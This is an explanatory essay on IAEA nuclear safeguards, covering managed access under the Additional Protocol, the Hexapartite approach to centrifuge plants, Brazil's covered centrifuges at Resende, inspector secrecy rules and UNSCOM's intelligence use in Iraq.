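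Part of the charge is commercial, because a Japanese fuel company has inspectors in its factory while its American competitor may have none. The American reply is that the competitor is eligible for the same inspections under the same procedures. That was a reasonable answer in the 1980s, since by the end of 1984 every American commercial plant making fuel for power reactors had been through either full safeguards or the lighter category. It later became a poor one. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee reported in 2004 that every inspection since 1993 had taken place at the request of the United States, to safeguard material left over from its weapons programme. Those inspections do little to even out the burden between competing companies.

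The other part is political. One group of states must prove that it has no bombs, while the other keeps its bombs and decides what inspectors may see. Defenders of the exclusion answer that it only follows a distinction the treaty already made. If the United States gave up the exclusion, it would still have its weapons, and the states without weapons would still have promised never to build any. This is a good answer for weapons sites, but it doesn't explain why the exclusion should also cover activities at civil sites. The weapon states offered to open those sites because the treaty treated the two groups differently.

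The United States was careful not to set a precedent for other governments. The Senate attached conditions and understandings to its approval of the protocol, but none was a formal reservation, which would have exempted the United States from part of the treaty. Hirsch warned that a reservation might have encouraged states such as Iran to attach their own and make their protocols meaningless.

### Do the offers verify anything?

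Critics can also say that the offers place little burden on the weapon states and verify little, and the inspection numbers support this. Hirsch counted 18 inspections between 1980 and 2004 in the United States, where more than 250 facilities were eligible. That looks too low for a count of individual visits, because the IAEA was selecting reactors and fuel factories for regular inspection throughout the 1980s. It may instead be a count of facilities, which would still be only a small part of those eligible. In 2022, the five weapon states together had ten facilities under safeguards.

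The IAEA also draws modest conclusions from this work. For 2024, it found that nuclear material in the selected facilities had stayed in peaceful activities or "had been withdrawn from safeguards as provided for in the agreements" (*Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*, Nuclear Engineering International). That statement would still be true if a state gave proper notice and moved all of the material to a nuclear weapons factory. It rules out a withdrawal that breaks the agreement, but a nuclear-weapon state has little reason to attempt one when it can give notice.

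Defenders reply that the purpose was always to encourage other states to join the treaty, not to verify non-diversion. The two sides state this aim in the preamble to the 1977 agreement and add that the IAEA shouldn't spend more than it requires. The agency has a limited number of inspectors, and sending them to American reactors leaves less time for countries where a missing fuel rod could mean a secret weapons programme. Access to American sites may also help indirectly, because the United States expects the IAEA to use it to develop techniques for finding undeclared activities in states without nuclear weapons.

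It is harder to tell whether the offers still encourage other states. US officials called the American signature a significant factor in many states' early decisions to accept the Additional Protocol, but they were trying to persuade the Senate to approve it. Hirsch expected US ratification to speed up adoption by other states, but many evidently didn't wait for it. The Senate committee counted 39 protocols in force in March 2004, and Hirsch counted 61 that November, when the United States had still not ratified.

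The exclusion also isn't the main reason for the small number of inspections. The government had already decided it could open the more than 250 American facilities on the 2004 list, and the IAEA had selected almost none of them. With more money, the IAEA could have inspected many more American companies without going near a weapons site.

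## How does managed access let inspectors in while hiding secrets?

Unlike the United States, a state without nuclear weapons can't exempt a building on security grounds. If it has an Additional Protocol in force, it may have to admit inspectors to places containing things it doesn't want them to see. Under managed access, the state lets the inspectors in but first covers, removes or switches off whatever they don't need for their check.

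Rockwood (2018) explains in *Evaluation of the Impact of the Model Additional Protocol on Non-Nuclear-Weapon States* that a state with a comprehensive safeguards agreement must accept every measure in the model if it signs an additional protocol. However, almost all of the 20 states in her survey reported fewer IAEA visits once their protocols were in operation.

### Which places, and on what notice

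What inspectors may do during complementary access depends on where they are.

| Place | What inspectors may do | If the state can't give access |
|---|---|---|
| Any building on the site of a nuclear facility, or a decommissioned facility | Look around, take environmental samples, use radiation detectors, apply seals | The protocol offers no substitute |
| Uranium mines, and declared places with ore concentrate, exempted material or certain waste | Look around, count items, measure and sample material, read records about it, take environmental samples | The protocol offers no substitute |
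| Other declared places, such as a factory for centrifuge parts or a laboratory doing fuel research without nuclear material | Look around, take environmental samples, use radiation detectors, read relevant production and shipping records | It must make every reasonable effort to satisfy the agency by other means |
| Anywhere else the agency names | Take environmental samples, then look around and use radiation detectors if the samples don't settle the question | It must make every reasonable effort at an adjacent place or by other means |

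The IAEA can visit a nuclear site or a mine without suspecting a violation, but the Additional Protocol forbids it to check declarations "mechanistically or systematically". To visit a parts factory or an undeclared building, it must have a question about the state's declaration or have found an inconsistency in it. The question can come from any information the agency holds, according to *Review of the Negotiation of the Model Protocol Additional to the Agreement(s)* (Rosenthal, Saum-Manning and Houck, 2010). The agency must normally let the state explain the question or inconsistency before the visit, unless the delay would defeat the visit's purpose. Neither the safeguards agreement nor the protocol exempts military sites, as Kerr and Nikitin note in *States' Obligations Under Additional Protocols to IAEA Comprehensive Safeguards Agreements* (2017).

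The agency gives at least 24 hours' written notice, stating its reasons and what it plans to do. If inspectors are already on a site for an inspection or a design check, the agency can give two hours' notice for any other building there, or less in exceptional circumstances. In a guide for governments, the IAEA (2014) describes a visit to a research reactor where an inspector handed over a written notice at the meeting on the second morning. The agency wanted to see the site's waste treatment and storage buildings, take photographs and interview staff.

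Several governments had asked for much longer notice. Egypt proposed 48 hours for every location, and Syria and Saudi Arabia later suggested 48 or 72. The agency's staff had argued earlier in the talks that an inspector who asks what is behind a door in the control room shouldn't have to wait a day to find out, though access to a locked building next door might require some notice. The staff also reported that during field trials, inspectors already at a location reached the place they asked for within 15 minutes in 34 of 35 cases.

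The length of notice also affects what a plant can hide. Two hours is enough time for a manager to lock up drawings and cover a few machines, but not to dismantle an enrichment cascade and scrub the dust off the walls.

### What Article 7 says

Article 7 of the model protocol has three paragraphs. Under the first, if the state asks, it and the agency "shall make arrangements for managed access" for any of these purposes:

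- "to prevent the dissemination of proliferation sensitive information";
- "to meet safety or physical protection requirements";
- "to protect proprietary or commercially sensitive information".

The same paragraph limits these arrangements, which "shall not preclude the Agency from conducting activities necessary to provide credible assurance" that the location has no undeclared nuclear material or activities. Those activities include resolving any question about whether the state's declaration is correct and complete, and any inconsistency in it.

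The second paragraph lets a state say in its declaration where it may want managed access. The third lets the state use managed access before it and the IAEA have agreed on detailed procedures.

As the word "shall" implies, the agency can't refuse to arrange managed access when the state has a valid ground for it. But managed access only limits what inspectors learn during a visit. Rosenthal and colleagues stress that it doesn't reduce what the state has to declare, so a government can't leave a centrifuge-parts factory off its declaration by arguing that it would cover the machines anyway.

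### How national security dropped out of the text

IAEA staff left managed access out of the protocol's first draft because ordinary safeguards agreements already had clauses on sensitive process steps and unusual circumstances. They added an article on managed access to the second draft because the protocol would open many more places and records to inspectors. The article covered only commercial secrets and safety.

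When Committee 24, the negotiating body set up by the Board, discussed the article in July 1996, several states without nuclear weapons asked for more protection. Belgium wanted the article to cover physical protection. Germany wanted it to cover information that could help others build weapons, and pointed to the agreement under which Germany, the United States, Britain and the Netherlands had kept centrifuge technology classified since the late 1950s. Germany also proposed making managed access compulsory. Australia suggested adding national security. In written proposals after the meeting, Germany asked the committee to include "classified" information, and Mexico asked it to include "confidential or restricted" information.

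The Netherlands objected in October that a state could label whatever it wanted as classified. The United States also wanted a short list and warned against a text that would subject everything to managed access, though it said that inspections with the former Soviet Union had shown managed access could protect secrets and still provide assurance. Physical protection fared better because its supporters had concrete cases. Germany mentioned site maps that must not leave the premises, and Australia mentioned plants in zones of tension, where inspectors have no need to know the guarding arrangements.

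The chairman's next draft put "information related to national security interests" in square brackets because the committee hadn't agreed on it. In January 1997 Australia, which had first proposed national security as a ground, said the phrase was open to too many interpretations and suggested physical protection and proliferation-sensitive information instead. Germany supported the change, and the chairman's wording became the final text. For states without nuclear weapons, this replaced a ground that could have covered almost any military building with two that relate more closely to nuclear risks.

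The committee also argued over the limit on managed access. Brazil wanted inspectors only to resolve specific inconsistencies, and tried to delete the words about undeclared material and activities. Germany said that nobody can determine that something is absent. The agency's staff answered that this should be possible at a specific location, though they didn't claim to do it for a whole country. The committee finally replaced "determine the absence" with "provide credible assurance of the absence", a more modest standard that an inspector can meet. The United States suggested adding the word "credible".

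During the negotiations, South Africa complained that no state could keep an up-to-date list of every room where it might want restrictions, so advance warning from states became optional. The IAEA's guide goes further than Article 7 and says that states "are required" to give notice when they expect to use managed access. Rosenthal and colleagues found nothing in the record about how the two sides should work out arrangements when an inspector has given only two hours' notice. Plants can prepare for this by rehearsing, and the IAEA's guide reports that several states have held mock visits, either around a table or on site.

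### Covers, routes and random rooms

The United States and the IAEA agreed on a list of methods for managing access under the American protocol. According to *U.S.-IAEA Safeguards Agreement*, the host may clear sensitive papers from offices, cover displays and equipment, log off computers and turn off devices that show data. It may also restrict instruments and environmental samples to the purpose of the visit and, in exceptional cases, admit only individual inspectors to part of a location. None of these methods is technically difficult, but it is hard to choose a restriction that protects the secret without hiding what the inspector needs to know.

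The instruments a company can reasonably refuse depend on what the inspector is checking. Inspectors sometimes use X-ray fluorescence to identify non-nuclear materials such as metals. An inspector looking for uranium dust doesn't need it, so a company with a secret alloy can reasonably ask her to leave the instrument outside. If she needs to know whether a pipe is made of a metal suited to enrichment, the same request would stop her from finding out.

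Hosts and inspectors can also agree on a route that avoids proprietary machines or areas of high radiation. Photographs need more negotiation. At one location described in the IAEA's guide, security staff escorted the inspectors, helped them frame pictures that left out sensitive objects, and then reviewed the pictures with them. Elsewhere, the agency may leave the originals on site under its own seal, or take them to Vienna while the operator keeps copies.

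If a site has many similar rooms, the inspectors can choose some at random. Suppose there are 20 rooms and they may enter five. If the state has hidden something in one room, they have a 5 in 20 chance, or 25%, of picking it. If the hidden work takes up four rooms, their chance of entering at least one of those is

1 − (16 × 15 × 14 × 13 × 12) / (20 × 19 × 18 × 17 × 16) ≈ 72%.

Inspecting rooms chosen at random works much better for finding a large operation than for finding a single laboratory. It fails if the host can move things after learning which rooms the inspectors have picked.

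Sometimes every restriction would hide too much from inspectors, and the host has to offer another way to answer their question. It might lift one corner of a cover, or let them look into a room from the doorway. Brazil's covered centrifuges are the best-known case of a state and the IAEA arguing over how much of a machine inspectors need to see.

### A swipe sample in a missile workshop

In a hypothetical case, a state without nuclear weapons has a military workshop that makes missile casings. The agency receives information that engineers there once tested centrifuges with uranium gas, and the state has never declared the building. The agency asks for an explanation, and the state replies that the workshop has only ever made missile parts. The agency then gives 24 hours' notice that it will come to take swipe samples.

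The state can't get managed access simply by pleading military secrecy. It could instead call its method of shaping the metal proprietary, or argue that missile designs are proliferation-sensitive because a missile can carry a warhead. The negotiators were thinking mainly of centrifuge technology, but the final text doesn't define "proliferation-sensitive", and Rosenthal and colleagues conclude that the state decides which items belong in each category. The agency probably wouldn't contest this, since it doesn't need to know how the casings work.

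Under managed access, staff lock away the drawings, shut down the computers, cover the casings and mark a path across the floor for the inspector to follow. At an undeclared place, the inspector may only take samples at first. She has no right yet to examine the machines or use a radiation detector, though she has to see what she is wiping.

The inspector should choose which spots to wipe for dust. Good ones include ventilation grates and the tops of filing cabinets, where old dust collects and cleaners rarely go. If she wants to wipe a covered machine, the state could let her reach under the cover, so that she can collect dust without seeing the machine's shape. The later dispute over samples that Iranian staff took at Parchin, a military site, showed that it also matters who does the wiping.

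Inspectors typically take several swipes from the same place and leave one at the facility, so the state can have it analysed if the agency later reports enriched uranium. But having a spare swipe doesn't stop a laboratory abroad from also studying the missile alloy. The two sides can agree to restrict the analysis to nuclear material, but the state then has to trust the agency to keep to the agreement.

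The inspector can't announce a result on the day of the visit. Within 60 days of the visit, the agency must tell the state what it did there, and it must report the results within 30 days of establishing them. If the laboratory finds particles of enriched uranium that the state can't explain, the question remains open, and inspectors may return to look around and use radiation detectors.

A clean result is good evidence against the claim about uranium gas. It would be much weaker evidence against a claim that the workshop had made centrifuge rotors and shipped them elsewhere, because workers can shape a rotor without any uranium in the building. To check the rotor claim, inspectors would need to know something about the machines and what they produce. The state might let them measure the width of a covered casing, to show that the tools that formed it are far too large for a rotor. If the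 state refused even that, managed access would no longer meet the limit in Article 7.

### Managed access for chemical weapons

The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 uses many of the same methods. Any member can request a "challenge inspection" of another member it suspects of a violation. Inspectors can go to any facility, declared or not, according to the Center for Nonproliferation Studies. The US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Annex on Implementation and Verification* contains the rules.

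The annex explicitly allows the inspected state to take measures "necessary to protect national security", wording that the nuclear negotiators refused to include in Article 7. To balance this, it places heavier duties on the state. The state must allow as much access as it can, taking account of its constitutional rules on property and searches, and mustn't use these protections to hide a violation. If it covers an object or keeps inspectors out of a room, it must make every reasonable effort to show that the object or room is unrelated to the suspicion. Article 7 doesn't spell out such a duty and requires only that the agency can still do what is necessary.

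The convention is also more explicit about samples. The state may limit the analysis to checking for chemicals on the convention's lists, or their breakdown products. A company can thus keep its recipe secret while the inspectors learn whether the plant has handled a listed chemical. Inspectors mustn't record information clearly unrelated to the suspicion, or keep material that turns out to be irrelevant.

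The main weakness is the delay before inspectors get access. The state learns the location at least 12 hours before the team lands, and at an undeclared site it can then spend up to 108 hours on transport and on arguing about the boundary before it has to let them in. The total can reach five days, compared with 24 hours under the Additional Protocol. To compensate, inspectors watch the exits, search departing vehicles on a managed-access basis, and take air, soil and wipe samples around the perimeter. They can't search people or private cars, so someone could still carry out a small item.

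Nobody knows how well managed access under the Chemical Weapons Convention would work in a real dispute. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Greengarden, 2020) called a request for a challenge inspection "uncharted territory" because no member had ever made one. The IAEA's version of managed access has fewer written details but has been used much more.

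### Warrants in the United States

In 1996 Argentina warned Committee 24 that getting access to private property might take more than 24 hours. The United States has the same difficulty because its constitution protects owners against unreasonable searches, and it passed a law in 2006 to deal with it.

*22 USC 8122* requires the government to give the owner or operator a written notice for each visit. The notice lists the inspectors' names, the purpose, the planned activities, the expected time and the reason for choosing that location. The owner can then refuse "for any reason or no reason", according to the U.S. Code's *Foreign Relations and Intercourse*.

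If that happens, the government can ask a judge for an administrative search warrant, normally without the owner present. In its affidavit, the government must list the areas and documents to search and promise that the inspectors will stay within the protocol. It must also show that it chose the location based on either specific evidence that a required report is wrong or incomplete, or a reasonable general plan with neutral criteria. The general plan matters because the IAEA can visit many places without suspecting anyone. A judge who receives a proper affidavit must issue the warrant promptly.

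For visits at two hours' notice or less, the government can enter without consent or a warrant as far as the constitution permits. Anyone who wilfully obstructs an authorised visit faces a civil penalty of up to $25,000 a day. If the IAEA can't get access to the place it named, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) may ask a neighbouring owner for consent instead.

The law also bars inspections from covering data on finances, sales, prices, staff, patents, environmental and health compliance, and research "unless required by the Additional Protocol". Without that exception, the rule could seriously restrict inspections, since the protocol covers research laboratories. With it, the rule mainly protects companies from requests that are irrelevant to the inspection. The rules for chemical inspections are similar, and *22 USC 6725* likewise lets an owner refuse consent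 until the government has a warrant.

These procedures take some power away from the executive, because officials have to justify each contested visit to a judge. They don't give the judge or the owner any say over whether the IAEA has seen enough.

### Who decides whether the inspectors have seen enough?

Under Article 7, the state decides which of its information is sensitive, within the listed grounds, and the agency decides what it must do to reach credible assurance. If the two conflict, the agency's judgment should prevail, because the article makes no exception to its rule that managed access must not prevent the agency from doing what that assurance requires.

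But the text doesn't say that the agency decides what is necessary. Greece proposed adding "it (the Agency) deems necessary". The chairman thought the addition superfluous because there was already a general understanding that the agency would decide. Rosenthal and colleagues treat his statement as settling the matter, and no state is on record as contradicting him. It would still have been wiser to accept the Greek wording, because a government in a dispute can now point out that the treaty doesn't say who decides, and the agency has to rely on the minutes of a meeting.

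Inspectors can't remove a cover by force, but the agency decides what to conclude about the state. If the state has a protocol, the agency can conclude that all its nuclear material remained in peaceful activities only after dealing with every question and inconsistency it found. Otherwise it concludes only that declared material remained in peaceful use. Rosenthal and colleagues report that 82 states had both a safeguards agreement and a protocol in force in 2007. Of these, 47 received the wider conclusion, and the agency was still evaluating the other 35. Since a state can lack the wider conclusion for ordinary reasons, such as an unfinished evaluation, withholding it puts only mild pressure on a government determined to keep a room closed.

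Kerr and Nikitin write that if the state keeps refusing, the Director General can call for a special inspection, which might need the Board's approval. The Board can also demand access as an urgent matter or report the state to the Security Council. The protocol sets no fixed deadline for any of these steps, and the negotiators of the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran tried to fill that gap with a 24-day procedure for disputed sites.

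## When do commercial secrets justify covering equipment?

Industry feared for its trade secrets thirty years before Article 7. During the Non-Proliferation Treaty negotiations in the late 1960s, countries without nuclear weapons, including West Germany and Japan, worried that inspectors would carry designs from one company's plant to another's. According to the IAEA, they also worried about keeping their contracts confidential. An inspector who reads a fuel factory's shipping records learns who its customers are and how much they buy.

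President Johnson's 1967 offer to open American civil plants to inspection addressed the unequal burden, but an inspector could still remember what she saw. The inspection rules of the time, reprinted in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026), didn't prevent that either. They required IAEA staff to protect commercial secrets and to request only the minimum of design information. But under their general rule on access, the agency "may inspect" safeguarded material and the main nuclear facilities, so a company depended heavily on the inspector's discretion.

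Measuring material at strategic points offered firmer protection. All the uranium in a fuel factory must pass through a few places, such as the scales where powder arrives and the store where finished fuel waits for shipment. If inspectors measure it there, they can tell whether any has gone missing without learning how the company presses and bakes its pellets. The treaty's preamble endorses this principle, and the 1971 model agreement applied it to routine inspections. The IAEA presented the rule as a guarantee against undue interference.

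### Why centrifuge halls are harder

Limiting inspectors to strategic points works well at a fuel factory because its machines can't turn reactor fuel into bomb material. Centrifuges can make bomb material, and if the operator feeds them unrecorded uranium, the accounts for the declared cylinders will still balance. Inspectors therefore have a reason to enter the centrifuge hall, which is the room the company most wants to keep them out of.

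Even if a company accepts the commercial risk of leaving its equipment uncovered, its government would still have to keep the design from anyone who might use it to build a secret enrichment plant. A centrifuge from the 1970s has little commercial value today, but its design could still help a country make a bomb. A government can therefore have good reason to keep equipment covered long after the company has stopped needing the cover.

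### The Hexapartite Safeguards Project

Disagreement over access to sensitive areas delayed a standard approach to inspecting centrifuge plants by more than a decade, according to *The Hexapartite Safeguards Project* (Walker, 2017). In November 1980, six countries with an interest in the technology (Australia, Japan, the Netherlands, the United Kingdom, the United States and West Germany) began working on an approach with the IAEA and Euratom. The British, Dutch and West Germans ran an enrichment business together, Urenco, but struggled to agree on a joint position. Walker found in government papers that by late 1981 Britain and West Germany feared the Dutch would settle terms for the plant at Almelo without them.

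The project concluded on 4 February 1983 and recommended "limited-frequency unannounced access" to the cascade halls, along with ordinary inspection work outside them. Menzel, in *Safeguards Approach for Gas Centrifuge Type Enrichment Plants*, describes this as the best way to get credible safeguards while protecting sensitive information and limiting the burden on the operator.

The approach applies to plants that declare an enrichment of 5% or less. Outside the halls, inspectors weigh cylinders and take samples as they would elsewhere. Inside, they look for signs that the plant is enriching uranium above the declared level. They can compare the pipework with what they saw on their last visit, look for connections that would let someone draw off a different product, and measure the radiation from the gas in the pipes.

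The visits are few, so inspectors have less opportunity to study the machines. They can still deter cheating because the operator doesn't know when they will happen. Suppose inspectors enter on six days a year, each chosen independently and at random, and an operator misuses the plant for 60 days. The chance that at least one visit falls in that period is

1 − (305/365)⁶ ≈ 66%.

If the misuse lasted only five days and left no trace, the chance would be about 8%. The method therefore works best if changing the cascades and changing them back takes weeks.

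Inspectors must also get in quickly. The operator needs some time to put away sensitive items, but must not have enough to undo a change in the pipes. At Brazil's Resende plant, the operator had two hours.

*Gamma techniques for IAEA safeguards at centrifuge enrichment cascades* adds that the approach should apply equally to all technology holders. This mattered commercially because no company wanted to let inspectors into its cascade halls if a competitor could keep them out. The details took time to work out, and an IAEA negotiator recalls in PNNL's *The Path towards Strengthened Safeguards* that he was discussing the project with the United States and the Urenco countries in 1985.

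The approach has a gap unrelated to covers. Squassoni and Fite's *Brazil as Litmus Test* notes that critics complain that the IAEA doesn't verify how much each centrifuge can enrich. An operator could understate the plant's capacity and use the hidden capacity to make undeclared low-enriched uranium.

### Brazil's panels at Resende

The state company Indústrias Nucleares do Brasil (INB) operates the enrichment plant at Resende, but the Brazilian navy builds the centrifuges and leases them to INB. According to the Carnegie Endowment's *Brazil's Nuclear Kaleidoscope*, INB runs the machines without access to the technology. Brazil was therefore asking the IAEA to accept a secret that it also kept from the plant's operator.

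In April 2004, before its enrichment plant started up, Brazil barred inspectors from viewing many of the centrifuge components. They could only inspect the surrounding area and monitor uranium entering and leaving, the Arms Control Association reported. The IAEA wanted to see the centrifuges and the rest of the cascade hall to make sure nobody could divert material there. It was already inspecting ten other centrifuge facilities, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2004).

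Brazil said it was protecting a new kind of bearing. A centrifuge rotor spins so fast that friction wears out its supports, so designers commonly use a magnet to hold one end without contact. Brazil said its centrifuge used magnets at both ends, which would reduce wear and maintenance. NotiEn's *Brazil Stands Firm on Inspections, IAEA Backs Down* (2004) reported officials' claims that the technology was 30% more efficient and 25% more cost-effective than the technology in American enrichment plants.

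American plants then used gaseous diffusion, an older process that consumes far more electricity, so the comparison doesn't show that Brazil's centrifuges were better than Urenco's. Some critics said that Urenco had tried a similar bearing and dropped it as inefficient. Squassoni and Fite point out that outsiders couldn't know the plant's efficiency, because Brazil kept the technology secret.

Mohamed ElBaradei, then the IAEA's Director General, said that knowledge of centrifuges was already widespread and that inspectors visited enrichment plants in many countries without revealing secrets. But *Techno-Scientific Sovereignty and Echoes of the Cold War* (Primo, Barros and García Rodríguez, 2025), which defends Brazil's position, reports that he also admitted he didn't know what type of machine Brazil had. His argument about centrifuges in general was therefore a poor answer to the claim that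 Brazil's bearing was new.

Brazil also reportedly feared that two hours wouldn't be enough to shield the sensitive parts before an unannounced visit. An operator with that worry will want permanent covers, which are worse for inspectors because they never see what is behind them.

### The compromise

In September 2004 Brazil proposed to keep the centrifuges behind panels about two metres high but lower the panels slightly, so that inspectors could see the pipes leading to and from the machines. Three inspectors came on 19 October to see whether they could work under these restrictions. The head of Brazil's nuclear commission said they would also check the plant against the design information Brazil had sent to the IAEA (Dawn, *UN experts inspect Brazilian N-plant*, 2004). They saw pipes and valves, but the other centrifuge components stayed hidden.

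Inspectors returned in mid-November, and on 25 November ElBaradei announced an agreement in principle. He said it would allow "credible inspections" and still protect Brazil's commercial interests, according to Arms Control Association's *Brazil, IAEA Reach Inspection Agreement* (2005). Squassoni and Fite describe what were apparently the terms:

- Brazil could cover the bearings in the first module of the plant, which was to have four cascades.
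- It would redesign the centrifuge casings for later modules.
- The IAEA would use extra seals, cameras or similar measures at key points where uranium gas enters and leaves the cascades.

NotiEn called the outcome a win for Brazil in its headline, and the IAEA did give up its demand for a full view. But the IAEA had also moved Brazil far from its April terms, which only let inspectors monitor uranium entering and leaving. The dispute hurt Brazil too, by delaying the plant's operation (Los Angeles Times, 2004). A Brazilian diplomat insisted that the matter was routine and technical, and reminded an American colleague that 35 other Brazilian facilities were already under safeguards (Scoop's *Cablegate*).

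Inspections have continued since the arrangement was made. The *Annual Report 2024* (2025) of ABACC, the inspectorate shared by Brazil and Argentina, records joint inspections with the IAEA in both countries that year, including unannounced ones. According to ABACC, six of its inspectors and six from the IAEA trained in enrichment-plant procedures in December 2025, partly at Resende.

### What critics suspected

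Milhollin and Palmer (2004), in *Brazil's Nuclear Puzzle*, suspected that the panels hid the origin of the design. Their main evidence concerned Karl-Heinz Schaab, a former employee of a German firm that had developed centrifuges for Urenco. Germany wanted to prosecute him for selling centrifuge blueprints to Iraq, and Brazil arrested him in 1996. The Brazilian navy admitted that he had worked on secret projects for the military. Milhollin and Palmer argued that if inspectors saw the machines, they might discover that Brazil had obtained Urenco's data. INB called the article speculative. Schaab's work for Brazil makes the suspicion reasonable, but it doesn't establish that he supplied the Resende design.

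They also warned that the IAEA would find it hard to refuse Iran whatever it allowed Brazil. This was a better objection, since both countries had the same basic obligations under the treaty. The agency has to be willing to accept the same restriction at the plant of a government it doesn't trust, or have a technical reason for treating that plant differently.

Their estimates of the danger assumed that the plant would grow quickly. According to NotiEn, they estimated that it could produce enough uranium-235 for five or six warheads a year at first, and for 26 to 31 by 2010. In 2012 only three cascades were running. The Carnegie Endowment found that they produced 2,293 kg of uranium enriched to 4%, about 5% of Brazil's needs. The slow growth reduced the danger, but it doesn't show whether inspectors could do their job with the panels up.

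### What inspectors could check with the panels up

Inspectors could weigh and sample the uranium going into the cascades and coming out. They could also see the pipes and look for changes that would let the plant enrich uranium further than declared. According to the Arms Control Association, Brazil also allowed tests on the surrounding area. Dust there might reveal highly enriched uranium even if inspectors never saw the machine that made it. Primo and colleagues also report that inspectors could observe only the pipelines carrying uranium in and out.

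Inspectors could not see how the bearings worked or tell from the centrifuge's appearance where its design came from. The design's origin matters to anyone tracing illegal sales of centrifuge technology, but inspectors don't need to know it to verify that declared uranium is still in peaceful use.

The covers also made it harder to judge the plant's capacity. Suppose an operator declares that a plant can make 10 tonnes of 4% uranium a year when it can really make 13. The extra 3 tonnes would contain 120 kg of uranium-235, well over the 75 kg that the IAEA counts as one significant quantity at this enrichment. To make it, the operator would need extra natural uranium. If the waste contains 0.25% uranium-235, the amount needed per tonne of product is

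(4 − 0.25) / (0.711 − 0.25) ≈ 8.1 tonnes.

The operator would therefore have to bring in more than 24 tonnes of unrecorded natural uranium and connect it to the cascades. Surveillance at the feed points would have a good chance of detecting this, even if nobody could measure the machines. But it would miss a second feed point behind the panels, so inspectors had to be able to follow the pipes all the way around each cascade.

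On this evidence, Brazil had a reasonable case for hiding the bearings but a weak one for hiding the whole machine. According to the Carnegie Endowment, Pierre Goldschmidt, a former head of the IAEA's safeguards department, pointed out that a centrifuge's casing normally hides all the sensitive parts. Brazil's first casings may not have done so, which would explain why the compromise required new ones. A better casing protects the secret and leaves the rest of the hall in view. Designing one before building the plant is also cheaper. The Idaho National Laboratory recommends planning for safeguards from the earliest design stage because adapting finished facilities has been costly.

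### Samples, monitors and paperwork

Even when equipment is covered, inspectors could learn commercial secrets from samples and monitors. Operators have reasons to object to sampling, because a laboratory that receives dust from a centrifuge hall could identify the metal or fibre of the rotors as well as the uranium. An unattended monitor that continuously records enrichment and flow can reveal how often cascades break down and how much the plant actually produces. If the monitor sends its data abroad, the company also has to worry that someone will intercept it.

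Such equipment caused friction even at plants with long experience of inspectors. Squassoni and Fite cite a leaked memorandum by Bruno Pellaud, another former head of IAEA safeguards, about the agency's difficulties introducing new verification technology at Urenco's plants. The agency can reduce the commercial risk by encrypting the data, sending it after a delay or storing it on site. With a delay, however, inspectors may learn of a problem only after the uranium has gone.

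The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's (NRC's) *§ 75.13 Communication of information to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA)* lets American companies that submit particularly sensitive information to the NRC request that it not be physically sent to the IAEA. A company must normally keep the information confidential, identify the document or passage concerned, and give its full reasons when it submits the information. A request to withhold a document from the public doesn't count as a request to withhold it from the IAEA, because the IAEA's duty of secrecy may make it safe to show inspectors something that competitors shouldn't see.

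The NRC weighs the company's competitive position against the American promise to cooperate with the IAEA. If it grants the request, it chooses a place where inspectors can still readily examine the information. It can also stop inspectors from examining certain information at all, but only where the safeguards agreements allow this.

The American procedure makes a company justify its secrecy to an official who doesn't profit from it. Brazil had no comparably independent check on the secrecy at Resende. The state owned the operator, the navy owned the technology, and the head of the nuclear commission that was to license the plant publicly defended the restrictions.

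## Have inspections leaked secrets or served spies?

Brazil covered its centrifuges because it feared that inspectors would leave with the design. Iran accuses the IAEA of helping the people who killed Iranian scientists. Both objections assume that what an inspector learns can reach a rival or an enemy. The worst known case, in Iraq in the 1990s, mainly involved an inspectorate other than the IAEA. The IAEA's confidential reports do leak to the press, but there is much less evidence that its inspectors have given away designs or helped anyone choose targets.

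### The rules on secrecy

Paragraph 5 of ordinary safeguards agreements requires secrecy. Under the older inspection rules reprinted by the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, an employee may disclose a secret only to the Director General and to colleagues the Director General has authorised. The negotiators of the Additional Protocol wanted more detailed rules because the agency would receive more information. The first two drafts had no article on secrecy. Mexico asked for one, and Japan pointed out that the Chemical Weapons Convention had an annex on the subject.

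The result was Article 15, which requires the agency to maintain "a stringent regime" against disclosure. The regime must include principles for handling confidential information, conditions of staff employment and procedures for breaches. The Board must approve it and review it periodically. Several governments, including Iran, insisted that the regime also cover information from ordinary inspections.

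IAEA staff set out the detailed procedures in separate papers for the Board rather than in Article 15. They argued that security measures need constant updating and that writing them into the protocol would freeze them. All IAEA employees take an oath of service when they join. During the talks, the staff said they were also considering penalty clauses and better physical protection for files.

It is harder to punish someone who leaks secrets. The agency can dismiss an employee, but it has no criminal courts, and Brazil noted that it would be difficult to prosecute an inspector who had already left. Germany proposed that every member state treat a leak by IAEA staff as a breach of its own secrecy laws. South Korea wanted a small independent commission of states to monitor the rules. Article 15 includes neither proposal and leaves the staff and the Board to decide who should act after a breach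 and how. A retired inspector's risk of prosecution therefore depends mostly on the law of the country where she lives.

Rosenthal and colleagues wrote in 2010 that they knew of no breach of paragraph 5, and Spain had told the negotiators in 1996 that confidentiality had never been a problem at the agency. These statements are only mildly reassuring, because a company that loses a design may never learn how a competitor got it, and an intelligence service that recruits an inspector will try to keep that secret.

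### Spying through the inspections in Iraq

After the 1991 Gulf War, the Security Council set up the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) to find and eliminate Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and long-range missiles, while the IAEA dealt with the nuclear programme. Iraq hid what it could, and UNSCOM had no intelligence section, so in 1992 it asked governments for help. According to TIME's *Bugging Saddam* (1999), the United States lent UNSCOM a U-2 spy plane and supplied satellite photographs. Governments also lent it much of its staff, as its first head, Rolf Ekeus, said in *Shifting Priorities* (Scoblic and Rice, 2000).

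In 1995 an Iraqi general defected and revealed that the units hiding Iraq's weapons also guarded Saddam Hussein. Anyone who eavesdropped on them to find weapons would also learn about his security. *U.S. Says It Collected Iraq Intelligence Via UNSCOM* (Lippman and Gellman, 1999) reports that UNSCOM eavesdropped anyway. In 1996 and 1997 its inspectors carried radio scanners around Iraq, and couriers took the intercepts to Britain, Israel and the United States for analysis. In March 1998 US military intelligence agents entered Iraq as UNSCOM staff and installed hidden devices that sent intercepts by satellite to the National Security Agency, the American eavesdropping service.

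UNSCOM's leaders knew about this operation. According to Arms Control Today's *UN Creates New Panel to Review Iraqi Disarmament*, the United States shared only the intercepts relevant to disarmament with Richard Butler, who had succeeded Ekeus, and his American deputy, Charles Duelfer.

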